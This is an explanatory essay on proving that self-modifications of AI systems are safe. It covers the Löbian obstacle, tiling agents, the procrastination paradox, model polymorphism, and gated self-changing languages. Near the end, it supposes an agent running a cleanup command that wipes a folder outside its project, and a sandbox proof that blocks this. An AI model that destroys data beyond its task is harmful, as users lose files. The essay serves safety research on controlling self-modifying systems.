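Proving that a modification is safe gets harder when the new version will also use proofs to decide what to do. The current version can't predict in detail what a smarter new version will do, so it has to show that any action the new version takes will be acceptable because the new version will have checked it first.

Suppose the parent proves things in a formal theory *T* and the successor in a theory *T*′. Apart from a default action that the parent can check directly, the successor takes only actions it has proved safe. The parent would like to reason as follows:

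1. If the successor takes action *b*, then *T*′ proves "*b* is safe".
2. If *T*′ proves "*b* is safe", then *b* is safe.
3. Therefore, if the successor takes action *b*, then *b* is safe.

The parent can establish the first line by reading the successor's code. The second line requires it to trust the successor's proofs. In symbols, with □<sub>*T*′</sub>φ for "*T*′ proves φ", the parent needs

$$T \vdash \Box_{T'}\varphi \rightarrow \varphi$$

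for every statement φ of the relevant kind. The symbol ⊢ means that the theory on its left proves what follows.

Suppose parent and successor use the same theory, and let φ be the false statement 0 = 1. The second line then says that if *T* proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. This amounts to saying that *T* is consistent, i.e. that it never proves a contradiction. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem extends this to every statement:

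$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box_T\varphi \rightarrow \varphi, \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi$$

So *T* can prove "if *T* proves φ, then φ" only when it can already prove φ. To trust the successor in advance, the parent would need to prove that every action open to the successor is at least as good as the default. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the default would then have to be the worst possible policy.

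In the abstract of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. It can prevent an agent from approving even an exact copy of itself. Adding an axiom that everything the agent's theory proves is true doesn't help, because a theory with such an axiom about itself is inconsistent and can prove anything, including that a terrible action is safe.

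### Does the obstacle affect Gödel machines?

Fallenstein and Soares argue that a Gödel machine that rewrites itself into another Gödel machine with the same proof system has to trust that system's future proofs, which it can't do.

Leaving the code alone causes a similar problem. The target theorem compares switching to a rewrite now with continuing as the same machine, so the machine has to predict what its own verifier will approve later. It can't rule out that its proof system is inconsistent, and an inconsistent verifier might accept any rewrite, including, by luck, the best one possible. The machine therefore can't prove that any rewrite is strictly better than continuing.

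Schmidhuber proves that every self-change is the best available, but he explicitly assumes that the proof system is consistent, so the two papers don't contradict each other. His theorem describes the changes a Gödel machine would make if it found the proofs, and Fallenstein and Soares give reasons to think it often can't find them. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore improvements it can't prove, and remarks that people can't do much about those either. But people do sometimes adopt a program without proving that their own reasoning is consistent.

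One objection to the whole problem is that if people can predict their own future decisions reasonably well without a proof of consistency, the obstacle may come from using formal logic and may not affect other kinds of agent.

Fallenstein and Soares reply with an example that doesn't depend on formal logic. An agent wants a button pressed but doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, it will either press the button at the next step or have found a good argument that someone will press it later. Either way the button gets pressed, so it waits. It reasons the same way at every step, so nobody ever presses the button. They call this the procrastination paradox. The problem appeared in almost the same form in a system that Christiano and colleagues designed to use probabilities instead of proofs.

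The example shows that any agent can trust its future self too much. It is weaker evidence that agents without formal proofs will trust their successors too little. In MIRI's 2015 report on reasoning about successors, Fallenstein and Soares concede that real agents are unlikely to rely entirely on formal proofs, but defend proofs as the best available model of abstract reasoning.

### Ways around the obstacle

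The simplest remedy is to forbid changes to the verifier, the procedure that checks proofs. Fallenstein and Kumar's operating system could require, for each update, a proof that it is safe until the next replacement and a direct comparison showing that its replacement procedure is unchanged. People then need to establish only once that the verifier and its logic are sound, but the system can't improve the verifier. The protected layer that Wu and colleagues require for statistical gates follows the same idea.

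**Descending trust.** A parent can also trust a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let *T*<sub>0</sub> be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and let each *T*<sub>*n*+1</sub> be *T*<sub>*n*</sub> plus the axiom that whatever *T*<sub>*n*</sub> proves is true. A parent that uses *T*<sub>7</sub> can approve a successor that uses *T*<sub>6</sub>, which can approve one that uses *T*<sub>5</sub>, and so on. After seven rewrites, the agent uses *T*<sub>0</sub> and can't justify another rewrite in this way.

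A designer could start higher than seven, for example from *T*<sub>1,000</sub>. If Christiano is right that tens of modifications matter, not billions, the limit may rarely cause trouble in practice. But each version can still justify less than the one before, which is strange for a system that is meant to improve.

Fallenstein also found an endless sequence of theories in which each can prove that the next is reliable, so the agent can keep rewriting itself indefinitely. The guarantee covers only statements of a particular form, such as "at every time step, the AI has not destroyed the world", where a computer could check each time step separately. Many safety conditions have this form.

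**Model polymorphism.** This remedy lets one rule cover any finite number of updates. Let Safe(*t*, *v*) mean that version *v*, and any updated versions it permits, behave safely for *t* updates. Let *A*<sub>*t*</sub> be an assumption about infinite sets that gets stronger as *t* increases. The system installs version *v* only with a proof that, for every *t*, *A*<sub>*t*</sub> implies Safe(*t*, *v*). Fallenstein and Kumar show that

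$$\text{if } \vdash \forall t\,\big(A_t \Rightarrow \text{Safe}(t,v)\big),\ \text{ then } \forall t\,\big(A_{t+1} \Rightarrow \text{Safe}(t,v)\big)$$

Trusting the proof therefore shifts the strength of the assumption by one step, from *A*<sub>*t*</sub> to *A*<sub>*t*+1</sub>. But if the old version has to be safe for *t* + 1 updates, the new one has to be safe only for the *t* updates that remain after it is installed. The two changes cancel out, and because the rule holds for every *t*, the new version can apply the same rule to its own successor.

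The drawback is having to assume *A*<sub>*t*</sub>, which is roughly the statement that there are *t* nested "strongly inaccessible cardinals", infinite sets so large that the standard axioms can't prove they exist. Covering every *t* requires assuming the whole hierarchy. Set theorists often work with an even stronger assumption that implies it, so an error here is probably a smaller risk than an error in the model of the world.

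A later post, *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, says that model polymorphism and a second method, the "consistency waterfall", avoid both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. It doesn't present either method as a final solution, and one remaining concern is how an agent can trust its own reasoning.

### What lies outside the proof

All these remedies concern whether a system can trust a proof. They don't ensure that the proof is about the right thing.

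To prove that a modification is safe, someone first has to define "safe". An operating system that never overwrites a certain file can still send that file to a stranger or delete every other file on the disk. A longer list of forbidden acts helps, but the proof covers only what is on the list. "Does no serious harm to the user" is closer to what people want, but nobody knows how to write it as a formula about a computer's memory.

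The proof also depends on a model of the world. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) lists four conditions that a parent must prove before it builds a successor. Three are about the successor, which must have the right design, a default at least as good as the parent's, and a sound proof system. The fourth is about the world, and requires that if the parent tries to install the successor, exactly that successor will run, with probability 1.

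Soares calls this a very strong requirement, because cosmic rays, unexpected failures or other agents could interfere. A second, more realistic version of the theorem allows installation to fail. The parent then has to prove only that building the successor is still worthwhile on average, so the guarantee is again about an average. Suppose a failed installation has a value of −1,000 and a successful one has a value of 20, as in the register example. The parent could then go ahead with a failure chance of up to almost 2%.

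The first version of the theorem can hold in a world with simple, fully known rules. Soares's example is Botworld, a simulated grid in which robots can build and program other robots. An agent that knows its rules can prove what will happen when it programs another robot, but an agent connected to the internet has no complete list of rules.

Finally, a proof about a program applies only if the computer runs the program correctly. The Gödel machine's axioms include a description of its hardware, but Schmidhuber notes that all physical hardware makes errors. He therefore suggests a probabilistic version, in which each theorem is true only with some probability. For a one-in-a-billion danger, that probability has to account for the chance that the hardware fails, or that the model of the world or the definition of safety is wrong.

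### Programs that check their own changes

Fallenstein and Kumar implemented part of this theory, model polymorphism, in HOL4, a program that checks mathematical proofs. This took about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of supporting proofs. They didn't build the self-replacing operating system. According to MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper* (2015), they met difficulties that the earlier theory had not revealed. Their next goal was to model toy agents in HOL4.

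Milawa, another proof checker, already lets a user replace the whole checker if the user supplies a proof that the old checker could have proved everything the new one can. This avoids the Löbian obstacle because the proof only compares the two checkers and doesn't have to show that either is right. A new checker can find proofs faster, but it can't prove anything that was previously unprovable.

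*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) applies a similar rule to a programming language that can change itself. The design has three parts: the system being modified, a proposer that supplies a change with evidence for it, and a gate that checks the evidence. The proposer can be a language model, because only the gate has to be trusted. Amin argues that such systems are becoming practical because proof checkers now work on large programs and language models can write proofs.

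In the main example, a program can change the rule for applying functions. The gate requires a proof, checked by a program called Lean, that the change is a "conservative extension", meaning that it may add new results but must leave existing ones unchanged. One accepted change makes a number act as a multiplier, so that (2 3 4) gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The gate rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no valid proof exists for it.

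This non-regression rule covers every program that already gave a result, not just a sample of protected cases. But satisfying it doesn't show that the new results are harmless. In a language with commands for deleting files, a conservative extension could make a formerly meaningless expression delete a folder.

Amin's gate can itself change if another gate one level up approves the change. The paper leaves open which combinations of system and gate can't work, and how to set up the logic of repeated self-modification.

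The same rule would be hard to apply directly to a neural network. An interpreter follows exact rules, so it is reasonable to require all its old results to stay the same. Changing a language model's weights usually shifts the probabilities of many answers at once, so this requirement would rule out nearly every useful change. Scrivens's ball verifier, which he tried on learned controllers, uses a weaker condition, but its guarantee relied on an estimated constant.

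### Proofs of narrow properties

A proof of a narrow property can still be very useful. Suppose an agent can reach the disk only through a small program that blocks any attempt to change files outside the project folder. If someone proves that this program works and that the agent can't modify it, the data-destroying candidate can no longer wipe another folder by running its cleanup command in the wrong place. The proof needs no assumptions about the language model, so it remains valid after any change to the model's weights, memory or instructions.

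The protection is also the same whether the agent would attempt the harmful command once in 100 tasks or once in a billion. Tests would have to be repeated after every modification, but the proof remains valid as long as the small program and the hardware assumptions stay the same.

This narrows the question from everything the agent might do to a few commands. The blocking program wouldn't stop the agent from deleting the wrong file inside the project folder or sending a command that deletes files on another computer. The project file could be restored from a backup that the agent has no permission to change. Protecting other computers requires a similar limit on what the agent can send over the network, and the stricter that limit is, the fewer useful tasks the agent can do.
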